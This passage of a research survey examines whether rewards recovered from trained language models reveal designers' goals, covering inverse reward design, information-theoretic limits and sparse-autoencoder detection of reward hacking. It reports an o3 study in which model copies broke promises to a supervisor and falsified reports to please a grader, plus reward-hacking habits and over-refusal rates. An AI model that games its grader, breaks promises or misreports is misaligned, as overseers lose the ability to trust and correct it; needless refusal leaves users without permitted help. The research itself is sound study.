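The researchers explain this by how a training step on one response changes the score of another. In an explicit model, the step raises the other response's score if its hidden representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. These representations tend to reflect meaning, so the scores of paraphrases usually move together. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the tokens match. Matching tokens in similar contexts raise each other's scores, but different tokens can lower them, especially when each would have been a likely choice in the other's place. For example, "Yes" and "Sure" can both begin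 an answer that agrees, but raising the probability of "Yes" tends to lower that of "Sure" because next-token probabilities must sum to one.

The researchers prove an extreme case of this, in which all the training responses are single tokens and the hidden representations are fixed. An implicit model's accuracy on tokens it has never seen then stays at exactly 50%, but an explicit model can still rank those tokens correctly if its representations are well organised.

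Another proposed explanation was that implicit models have a harder task because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. To test this, the researchers used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit models ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, yet never wrote a valid route. This is possible because the log-ratio measures relative change, so a valid route can become a thousand times more likely and still be too improbable for the model ever to write. An investigator would therefore need the models' probabilities, not just their responses, to detect the preference for valid routes.

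These implicit models learned from fixed pairs of responses, as in DPO. A policy trained by reinforcement learning trains on its own varied wording, which may reduce the problem, but the paraphrase result is still a good reason not to trust a log-ratio for wording that training did not cover. The implicit models' lead on mathematics and code after chat training shows that departing from an explicit reward model can sometimes help. The researchers could see this because the test data included correct answers, and they leave the reason for future work.

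### Whether the model pursues a reward at all

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent pursues a reward, but a recovered reward could fit a language model's behaviour perfectly even if the model didn't pursue one.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes a model during training without becoming its goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button drives its training, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training never strengthened a desire to press it. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that, if it had to choose, would reliably take the reward and leave the task undone rather than do the task for no reward. Turner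 does not expect training to produce such an agent by default.

Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it need not produce models that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal, training favours wanting to reach the goal as much as wanting the reward. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people have different aims. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will eventually maximise reward, but they assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

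In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the strongest reply. He argues that once a model understands the world well, it will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the first approach. The disagreement then depends partly on how often the action that earns the most reward during training differs from the one that best completes the task. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argues that if there are always small differences, reasoning about the reward will almost always earn slightly more. Reward models create such differences when they give extra points for length or flattery.

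*when is reward ever the optimization target* mentions the writer Gwern's broader objection that reward is the target for many reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay covers only methods such as PPO, but these include the ones developers commonly use for language models. Language models' pretraining data also includes text about reward, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any reasoning about reward that they already do. Turner had not analysed this in 2022 but has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely, though Turner still does not expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimiser.

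The best evidence for Christiano's side comes from researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model following its grader behaves identically to one following its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader by fine-tuning two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

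The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. With the late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern. In 14 further tests, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the grader's influence over the model grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU laws, though not clearly in every test. The influence of those other three relative to one another changed comparatively little.

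This is strong evidence that training made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. It doesn't show that the model was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise also completed the task. The researchers' definition of reward-seeking also includes a model that satisfies the grader only as a means to another end.

If Turner is right, a recovered reward summarises the habits that training strengthened. It may predict the model's behaviour well in familiar situations, but there is little reason to expect the model to try to maximise it in new ones. If Christiano is right, the model may have a goal of satisfying the grader. The recovered reward then describes what the model believed the grader wanted, and those beliefs can change while the goal stays the same.

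The two late copies of o3 show how misleading the recovered reward could then be. Suppose an investigator compared both with the same reference model, using the same β. The recovered reward for breaking the promise, relative to keeping it, would be 4.2β higher for the copy that broke it 87% of the time than for the other late copy. For the early copies, the difference would be about 0.75β. The investigator might conclude that one late copy valued honesty much more than the other, although a shared tendency to follow the grader could explain how both behaved.

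## Why the model's behaviour alone cannot reveal the intended goal

Better data and methods could remove many of the differences between a recovered reward and the proxy reward. But even a perfect method, applied to a perfectly trained policy, would recover only the proxy reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Whether the policy contains more information about the intended goal than the proxy did depends on how the goal influenced the policy.

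### Information along the chain

If the intended goal influences the policy only through the proxy reward, someone who already knows the proxy reward learns nothing more about the goal by studying the policy. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory.

The theorem concerns mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a goal G and a proxy reward R it is

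I(G; R) = Σ p(g, r) · log( p(g, r) / ( p(g) · p(r) ) )

where the sum covers every combination of goal and proxy. It is zero if the two are unrelated. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and evidence that settles an even choice between two goals supplies one bit.

Now add the policy π, and assume that for anyone who knows R, also knowing G would not help to predict π. There are two ways to split up what R and π together reveal about G:

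I(G; R) + I(G; π | R) = I(G; π) + I(G; R | π)

The term I(G; π | R) is what π adds for someone who already has R, which is zero by assumption. The last term cannot be negative, so I(G; π) is at most I(G; R). An investigator computes the recovered reward R̂ from the policy, which adds one more link to the chain:

I(G; R̂) ≤ I(G; π) ≤ I(G; R)

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the inequality to the start of this chain, where a person's values lead to a judgement and the judgement leads to feedback. The feedback cannot carry more information about the values than either step lets through. Cao's proof stops at the feedback. Extending it to the policy and the recovered reward requires no new mathematics, but it does assume that information about the goal reaches the policy only through the feedback.

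Cao also uses Fano's inequality to calculate a minimum error rate. If there are M equally likely goals and the feedback carries C bits about which one is right, any learner that has only the feedback picks the wrong goal with a probability of at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. With 1,024 possible goals and 4 bits of feedback, the learner is wrong at least half the time.

A recovered reward can still be useful without adding information. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, similarly point out that a mathematics problem with a single answer already determines that answer, but somebody still has to work it out. A short list of recovered features might show a developer a length bonus that nobody had noticed among a reward model's billions of parameters. An outsider who has never seen the proxy reward can also learn a great deal from a reconstruction of it. But neither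 of them can use it to learn more about the intended goal than the proxy already contained.

### Two designers with the same proxy

Suppose one designer, Ana, wants correct answers, and another, Ben, wants answers that are both correct and thorough. Ana's raters happen to like long answers. Ben's raters look for thoroughness, and his reward model learns to use length as a sign of it. Both end up with the proxy reward from the four-response example, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a long one. Because they also start from the same reference model and use the same penalty strength, they get the same policy, which writes the long correct response 64.4% of the time.

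An investigator who receives this policy thinks it equally likely to be Ana's or Ben's. The first sample is a long correct response. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

odds of Ben to Ana = 1 × 0.644 / 0.644 = 1

A short wrong response would also multiply the odds by 1 (0.032/0.032). Even a million samples would leave the odds unchanged. Access to the policy's weights would not help either, because the two designers ran the same training on the same scores.

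Suppose the investigator then finds the designer's page of instructions to the raters, which calls for answers that cover every part of a question. If Ben was four times as likely as Ana to write such instructions, the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability that the policy is Ben's rises from 50% to 80%, a change that a million samples from the policy could not have produced.

An exact tie is an extreme case. Some goals lead to a given proxy more often than others, so the proxy can carry some information about the goal. Suppose 60% of designers with Ben's goal would have arrived at this proxy, but only 30% of those with Ana's. Identifying the proxy then moves the odds from even to 2 to 1 in favour of Ben's goal, a probability of 67%. Samples from the policy can bring the investigator to that figure by revealing the proxy, but further samples cannot raise it.

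### Why a narrower posterior doesn't help

A Bayesian method such as that of Bou and colleagues produces a distribution over rewards that gets narrower as the data accumulate. It is tempting to think that it is closing in on what the designers wanted. But under the same assumption about the chain, the probability of a goal given some samples is

P(goal | samples) = Σ P(goal | proxy) · P(proxy | samples)

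where the sum covers the possible proxies. More samples change only the second factor. As it concentrates on one proxy, the result approaches P(goal | that proxy), which is 67% for Ben's goal in the last example and 50% in the exact tie. If several rewards fit the policy equally well, the distribution doesn't even narrow to one proxy.

In the toxicity experiments by Bou and colleagues, the median uncertainty (entropy) of the method's predictions about pairs of responses fell from about 0.2 in the first round to almost zero by the third. The researchers rightly count this as reduced ambiguity about the model's objective, but that objective came from a toxicity classifier. If the classifier had consistently labelled one kind of insult non-toxic, more data would have increased the method's confidence that such insults were acceptable.

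The spread of the distribution does not reveal such mistakes. In the same experiments, the variance of a response's reward correlated at 0.989 with the response's distance from the data used in the fit, so high variance indicates unfamiliar text. A padded answer to an everyday question is familiar text, so the method could give its reward a low variance and still reproduce the proxy's error.

### Routes that bypass the reward

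This argument holds only if the designers' goal affects the policy solely through the proxy reward, and in practice the goal usually affects it in several other ways. One is through demonstrations, such as the example answers that InstructGPT's contractors wrote. People may leave padding out of the answers they write but like it when comparing two finished responses, so demonstrations can contain information about the goal that the proxy lacks. Pretraining text also contains a lot of information about what people want. Designers can train the model on documents that describe the intended behaviour, or put instructions in the prompts. They also choose the training prompts, and may read the outputs of several saved versions before deciding which to release.

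Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to measure the effect of pretraining text. One model was pretrained on ordinary web text. For another, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems behaved as the researchers wanted in high-stakes situations. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO training on 270,000 preference pairs. When given a choice between two actions in such situations, the model trained on the synthetic documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text.

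The preference data were the same, so the difference must have come from pretraining. The extra documents worked much like a written specification in narrative form. They were written to match the test questions, but before fine-tuning they also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. Documents can also have unexpected effects. Extra stories about misbehaving AI systems raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text.

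A policy can therefore contain intent that its proxy reward never had. But the log-ratio may remove it again, because it subtracts whatever the reference model already did. Before fine-tuning, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 45%. As a rough illustration, treat these averages as probabilities for a single question, and ignore small differences between the prompts used before and after fine-tuning. The log-ratio for the ordinary model then favours the aligned action by

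log( (0.66/0.34) / (0.55/0.45) ) = 0.46

The figure is zero for the model with the extra documents, because its rate was 9% both before and after. An investigator comparing the two recovered rewards would conclude that the better-behaved model gave less weight to good behaviour.

The investigator could avoid this by not subtracting the reference model, but that amounts to assuming that every response was equally likely before training. The recovered reward then favours whatever the policy tends to write. It would include the designers' intent along with stock phrases, popular misconceptions and everything else the model absorbed from its training text, some of which may conflict with the designers' wishes. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that current alignment tuning may leave in place any behaviour that a model treats as consistent with its pretraining, and notes that discussions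 of superintelligent AI focus heavily on the risk of misalignment.

### Learning from random rewards

The clearest case of a policy that does better than its proxy comes from training on random rewards. Mao and colleagues rewarded each response by the equivalent of a coin toss. They prove that such a reward carries no information about which answers are correct, provided that nobody uses the correct answers to choose between runs or decide when to stop. Under that condition, changing the definition of "correct" would not change the distribution of training runs.

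The researchers tested this on saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model, using synthetic arithmetic problems. One version was saved early in a late stage of pretraining that used more selective data, and its initial accuracy was 13.5%. Training on random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. If we again treat the averages as probabilities for one problem, the log-ratio for the best run is 3.1 higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. The proxy reward favoured neither answer, so here the recovered reward is much closer to the intended goal than the proxy is.

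Other research teams had already found improvements of this kind, and they disagree about the cause. According to a review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a well-known set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. The model had probably seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

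Mao and colleagues also used newly generated problems, so memorised test questions can't explain all of their gains. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the later version improved more. For one set of responses, it gained 13.7 points while the earlier version gained 2.9. What the model had already learned therefore affected how much it improved. Whether it remembered answers or knew how to calculate them, the information came from pretraining.

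The prompt also affected accuracy. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction, which stated what the designers wanted, had an effect that the reward could not have had.

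A recovered reward is still not trustworthy in general. Across twelve saved versions from the same late stage of pretraining, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. A reward recovered after one of the losses would tend to favour wrong answers, so an investigator would need the correct answers to know which recovered reward to believe.

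A recovered objective can capture more of the designers' intent than the proxy reward does if the model learned some of that intent from another source and the recovery method did not subtract it. But the model's behaviour doesn't show which parts of the objective reflect that intent. To distinguish them from everything else the model learned from the same source, the investigator needs other evidence, such as human-labelled examples or an independent judge.

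### Raters' goals and raters' mistakes

The raters' choices don't reveal the intended goal either, because a choice can reflect a mistake rather than what the rater wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for people in general. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

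Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. To prove this, let π be the observed behaviour and let p be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. More observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the behaviour. The identifiability results for Boltzmann-rational policies avoid this problem only because they assume a particular planner.

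Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such contrived ones. The researchers show this by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner p and reward R. Three of the simplest explanations for any behaviour are that the person wants nothing and just acts that way, that the person wants exactly what they do at each moment, and that the person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option. Also, for any sensible pair (p, R), there is a pair with the reward −R and a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it is given. The two negations cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer.

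These results assume a reasonable programming language, one that can express operations such as negation briefly. Informal arguments, rather than a proof, support the remaining step, that explanations people would find sensible are more complex than the contrived ones. One argument is that a sensible explanation would have to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

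Two raters may both usually pick the longer of two answers, one because they value length and the other because they value accuracy and wrongly treat length as a sign of it. If they make the same choices, those choices will produce the same reward model, although only the first rater wants longer answers. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for random errors but not consistent ones, so it treats the second rater's mistake as a preference.

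Recovering a proxy reward works as well as it does because developers know the training algorithm, which acts as the planner that turns the reward into a policy. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a rater gets from a goal to a choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, because observation alone cannot supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. For example, an investigator might assume that if a rater withdraws a choice after learning that the answer was false, the original choice was a mistake. That seems reasonable, but the rater could also have withdrawn the choice because the correction wore them down.

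### Modelling what raters believe

One such assumption is that raters correctly report how much they like what they think they are seeing. Lang and Forré (2025) work out its implications in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. For example, if a rater approved of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, that approval should count in favour of actually grasping the object.

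In their model, every response has features of various strengths, and the rater has a fixed weight for each feature. The rating is

rating = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (weight of the feature)

while the true value of the response uses the actual strengths in place of the believed ones. If the investigator knows what the rater believed about each response, the ratings become a set of linear equations for the weights.

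In one example, a rater evaluates four pieces of code based on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability that the rater misses. The believed strength of "vulnerability" is then zero in all four equations, so a reward can give it any weight, even one that treats vulnerabilities as desirable, and still fit the ratings perfectly.

Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the rater does notice, solves the problem. Suppose, using invented ratings, that the rater gives 2 to the code with the missed vulnerability and −3 to the new code. The rater believes that both are valid code and that only the new one is vulnerable, so the weight of a vulnerability must be −5. The code with the missed vulnerability is also vulnerable, so its true value is −3, not 2. The investigator can therefore correct the rating without asking the rater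 to look again.

More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the actual features of every possible response can be written as a weighted sum of the features the rater perceived in the samples. To use this result, the investigator must know the relevant features and the rater's beliefs about them. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify these exactly. They prove that a broader model of them is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal.

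If the original ratings were unavailable, a recovered reward could supply them for such a calculation. But correcting the rating from 2 to −3 depended on knowing that the rater had missed a vulnerability, and the policy contains no record of what the rater missed.

### Treating the proxy as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes another approach, treating the designer's choice of proxy reward as evidence about the goal, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The method computes P(goal | proxy), which is the most an investigator can learn about the goal from samples of the policy.

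The central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true goal. Suppose the goal gives a weight to each of several features of behaviour, and write w for the list of weights. Let φ be the average amount of each feature in the behaviour that a proxy produces during training. Then

P(proxy | w) = exp( κ · w·φ ) / Z(w)

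where w·φ is the value of that behaviour under the goal, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies that the designer could have chosen. The constant κ (β in the original paper) says how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp( κ · w·φ ) / Z(w)

In the researchers' main example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her training maps contain grass and dirt paths but no lava, so it doesn't occur to her to penalise lava. A robot that optimises her reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

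With inverse reward design, by contrast, the robot doesn't take the missing lava penalty as a sign that Alice doesn't mind lava. No behaviour on the training maps involves lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero for every proxy Alice could have chosen. The weight for lava then drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and the robot is exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before it received her reward. The robot then samples plausible weights and picks the route that does best under the worst of them, so it goes around the lava.

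In simulations on maps with 5% lava, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than those that took the proxy reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no "lava" feature and the engineers fitted the reward to raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The robot using inverse reward design had to work from squares the classifier had already sorted, inferring both a linear reward that matched the behaviour and how uncertain that reward was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They used only linear rewards and a simple model of designers' errors that does not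 cover systematic bias.

For a language model, the training prompts would take the place of the maps. If the prompts included no questions about drug doses, inverse reward design would treat the reward model's scores for answers to such questions as uninformative. To draw that conclusion, an investigator would need to know the training prompts and have some idea of which other proxies the developer could have chosen.

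### Flaws that nobody noticed during training

Alice didn't foresee lava when she designed her reward, but the reward worked well on the maps she tested. Inverse reward design is meant to handle this kind of oversight. It fails when the flaw already affects behaviour in training and the designer doesn't notice, because the method then treats the bad behaviour as something the designer approved of.

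The length bonus in the four-response example is a flaw of this kind. Suppose the designer could have used either the proxy with the bonus or one that rewarded only correctness. Both policies are right 88% of the time, but the share of long responses is 73% with the bonus and 50% without it. Consider three possible goals, all of which give 1 for a correct answer. They differ in whether they subtract 0.5 for a long answer, ignore length or add 0.5. With the three goals equally likely at first and κ set to 10, the formula gives:

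| The designer's attitude to length | Chance of choosing the proxy with the bonus | Probability of this goal after seeing that proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it | 24% | 16% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 33% |
| Likes it | 76% | 51% |

If the bonus for long answers got into the reward model by accident, it is not evidence that the designer likes long answers. The method still concludes that the designer probably does, because its formula assumes that someone chose the bonus over a version without it. An investigator who knew the bonus was accidental would consider the three goals equally likely. The method would make the same mistake with OpenAI's goblins, since the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured creature words in outputs from OpenAI's own training runs.

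### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

As a remedy, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the designer's single choice of a proxy reward with a series of smaller choices. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts the reward for a flight-booking assistant until it picks the non-stop $7 flight she wants. She dislikes overnight flights but never penalises them, because the assistant never wrongly picked one while she was testing it. Later it books a cheap overnight flight.

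Ordinary inverse reward design represents uncertainty about Alice's view of overnight flights but can't resolve it, because its only evidence is that the $7 flight was the best on offer. In the active version, Alice therefore chooses between two rewards that ignore stopovers but treat price and overnight travel differently. One would select an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. She wouldn't have booked either, but she chooses the first, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

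Comparisons between second-best options can reveal much more than a single choice. A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of five proxies gives one of five possible answers, but comparing the proxies in pairs can establish which of 120 complete rankings the designer holds. The algorithm selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the designer's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true goal were known. It therefore tends to avoid questions that are uncertain only because the designer would answer them more or less at random.

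In tests on flight booking and a navigation task, as few as five answers to small, randomly chosen questions led to better decisions in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design. Actively choosing the questions helped further, and the method often recovered the true reward completely. However, Mindermann and colleagues simulated the designer's answers with the same formula the method used to interpret them. Real designers make mistakes that the formula doesn't describe, so these results are probably optimistic.

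The designer's answers are new evidence about the goal that did not pass through the original proxy, so that proxy's data-processing limit does not apply to them. The method can still misread them if it also counts an accidental proxy as a deliberate choice. Suppose the designer with the length bonus sees outputs from both policies and picks the reward without the bonus. If the method starts from the probabilities in the last column of the table, this answer only makes liking and disliking length equally probable again. If it leaves out the accidental bonus and starts from equal probabilities, the same answer makes disliking length the most likely goal, at 51%.

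The method must also query the designer about the right features. The flight-booking system could ask about overnight travel because that was on its list of features. A designer choosing between two padded answers has no chance to object to padding, and one who shares the raters' mistaken belief that longer answers are more accurate may choose the length bonus again, this time deliberately.

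## Checking recovered features against an independent judge

A designer can answer questions about a flight-booking reward because it has only a few named features. The rewards that Beigi and colleagues recovered from language models are networks with 98 million parameters, and no designer could answer questions about each one. An investigator first has to split such a reward into parts that people can describe. An independent judge of responses can then help sort those parts into wanted and unwanted ones. The judge can be a person, a model or a written standard, as long as it played no part in the proxy reward.

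### Splitting a reward into features

The reward network turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, h, and its last layer combines them with fixed weights w to produce the reward. A single entry of h seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Beigi and colleagues therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild h from a large dictionary of patterns while using only a few of them at a time:

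h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Each pattern dᵢ is a list of numbers the same length as h, and fᵢ is the pattern's strength in a response. The dictionary contains many more patterns than h has entries, but the autoencoder keeps only the largest few strengths and sets the rest to zero. Patterns that occur this selectively are often easier to interpret, and researchers call them features. Training penalises the difference between h and its reconstruction, plus any error this difference causes in the reward.

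Because the last layer is a weighted sum, the reward splits in the same way:

reward ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant, where ωᵢ = w·dᵢ

A feature's contribution to a response's reward is its weight multiplied by its strength. If repetition has a weight of 0.25 and a strength of 2 in a response, it adds half a point to the reward.

### Diagnosis from known hacked responses

To find the unwanted features, Beigi and colleagues start with a set of hacked responses, which scored well on the proxy reward but which someone has already identified as bad. They calculate each feature's average contribution to the reward of these responses. A high average isn't enough to condemn a feature, since helpfulness may contribute a lot to hacked and normal responses alike. They therefore compare it with the feature's usual contribution:

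Hᵢ = (average contribution on hacked responses − usual average) / usual standard deviation

The normal values come from the responses used to train the autoencoder. The researchers flag a feature if it raises the reward of hacked responses on average and its Hᵢ is above 2, meaning it is more than two standard deviations above normal. They also check that random sets of responses would rarely produce a value that high.

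This procedure flagged 22 features for a model with a length bias. GPT-4o summarised the passages in which each feature was strongest, and the researchers grouped the summaries into verbose elaboration (8 features), restatement (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and list-like padding (3). The procedure flagged 19 features for a model that refused too often, made up of refusal templates (7), deference and hedging (7) and phrases invoking safety (5).

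The researchers then used the total contribution of the flagged features to tell hacked responses from normal ones. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The synthetic setting has a known "gold" reward in place of the intended goal, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

| Score used for detection | Synthetic setting | Length bias | Over-refusal |
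|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged features | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Proxy reward | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Simple rule for that setting | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

These are good results, although the researchers also mention a precision above 90% that none of their tables report.

The threshold of two standard deviations can miss common habits. Suppose a feature is either present or absent and always adds the same amount to the reward. If it occurs in a share p of ordinary responses, Hᵢ is at most √((1 − p)/p), even when every hacked response has the feature. This limit exceeds 2 only when p is below 20%. In the four-response example, at least half of the responses are long under either model, so the test would never flag length, however large the bonus for it. Beigi and colleagues probably avoided this problem because their features have graded strengths and divide length into rarer habits such as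 restatement.

### Who supplies the verdict

Beigi and colleagues write that their method finds these patterns without anyone specifying them in advance. Nobody had to name restatement or hedging, but someone had to label the hacked responses, and the researchers estimate that the method needs about 100 to 500 of them. They acknowledge that this requires some prior knowledge of what hacking looks like, which limits the method's use against unexpected flaws.

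Suppose an investigator labelled 200 unusually helpful answers as hacked and gave them to the method. The policy, the recovered reward and the autoencoder would stay the same, but the method could flag the features that make those answers helpful. The information about which features are unwanted comes from the labels, and so from outside the policy.

Researchers can decide what shouldn't affect the reward instead of relying on examples of reward hacking. *SteerRM* (2026) starts with pairs of responses written in different formats or styles, identifies the features in a reward model that respond to format, and suppresses them when the model scores new text. The person who chooses the pairs has decided that format shouldn't affect the reward.

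Attempts without such guidance have been less successful. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier attempt to explain a reward model's scores, expressed doubt that its method as it stood would find accidental features across a large dataset without supervision, partly because it had not found all the features that affected the reward.

### Repairing the reward

Flagging some features divides the reward into a clean part and a hacked part. Beigi and colleagues test four ways to retrain the policy. The first rewards only the clean part. The second also subtracts a multiple of the hacked part as a penalty. The third rewards the clean part while keeping the hacked part below a limit, typically 10–20% of its original average. The fourth needs no further reinforcement learning. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it on the one that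 scores best after subtracting the hacked part.

In this table, the gold reward and the gap (proxy reward minus gold reward) come from the synthetic setting. The refusal rates come from the over-refusal setting.

| Training | Gold reward | Proxy–gold gap | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| With a KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
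| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Subtracting the hacked part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Limiting the hacked part | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Subtracting the hacked part reduced the gap between the proxy and gold rewards from 1.86 to 0.41. The gold reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38, while the proxy reward, calculated by adding the gap to the gold reward, fell from 5.38 to 4.79. This is strong evidence that labelled examples and a recovered reward can together correct a known flaw.

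### Testing one feature at a time

An investigator can have a judge assess each feature that the reward favours, instead of collecting responses already known to be bad. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, do this for Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that topped a leading benchmark at the time. They tested the reward model directly, but the same test applies to any function that scores text, including a recovered reward.

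The test uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, in a single trait. Simply comparing responses that have a trait with responses that lack it would mix up its effect with others. Answers that quote an expert, for example, may also be longer and more detailed. The researchers instead have a language model add the trait to an existing response and change as little else as it can. For a trait A, they then calculate

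R(A) = average of [ reward with the trait − reward without it ]

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the trait

with ties counting as half. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A trait counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 50%, so that the reward model favours it and the judge does not.

A language model looked at responses and their rewards and suggested candidate traits that distinguished high scores from low ones. The researchers kept the traits on which the reward model and the judge disagreed most, had a language model propose variations, and repeated the process. They searched 20 topics and ended with 17 candidates from seven of them. On new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

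The table gives four of those ten, followed by one that failed. The ranges cover the three rewriting models.

| Trait | Topic | Change in reward | Judge prefers the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
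| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% |

The reward model clearly favoured "Hope this helps!", but the judge had no preference, so the trait did not count as a bias. Two other candidates failed for the same reason. Of the remaining four, two failed because the reward model's preference was not clear enough, and two failed because neither the reward model's result nor the judge's was clear enough.

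The search found the reward model's preference for triple spacing by accident. One sampled response contained a typing error, which led the language model to suggest spelling mistakes as a trait. The reward model gave lower scores for spelling mistakes and repeated words, but a higher score for the next variation, extra spacing. The preference depends on the topic. Triple spacing added 2.37 points to the scores of replies about conspiracy theories and subtracted 3.68 points from those of workplace emails.

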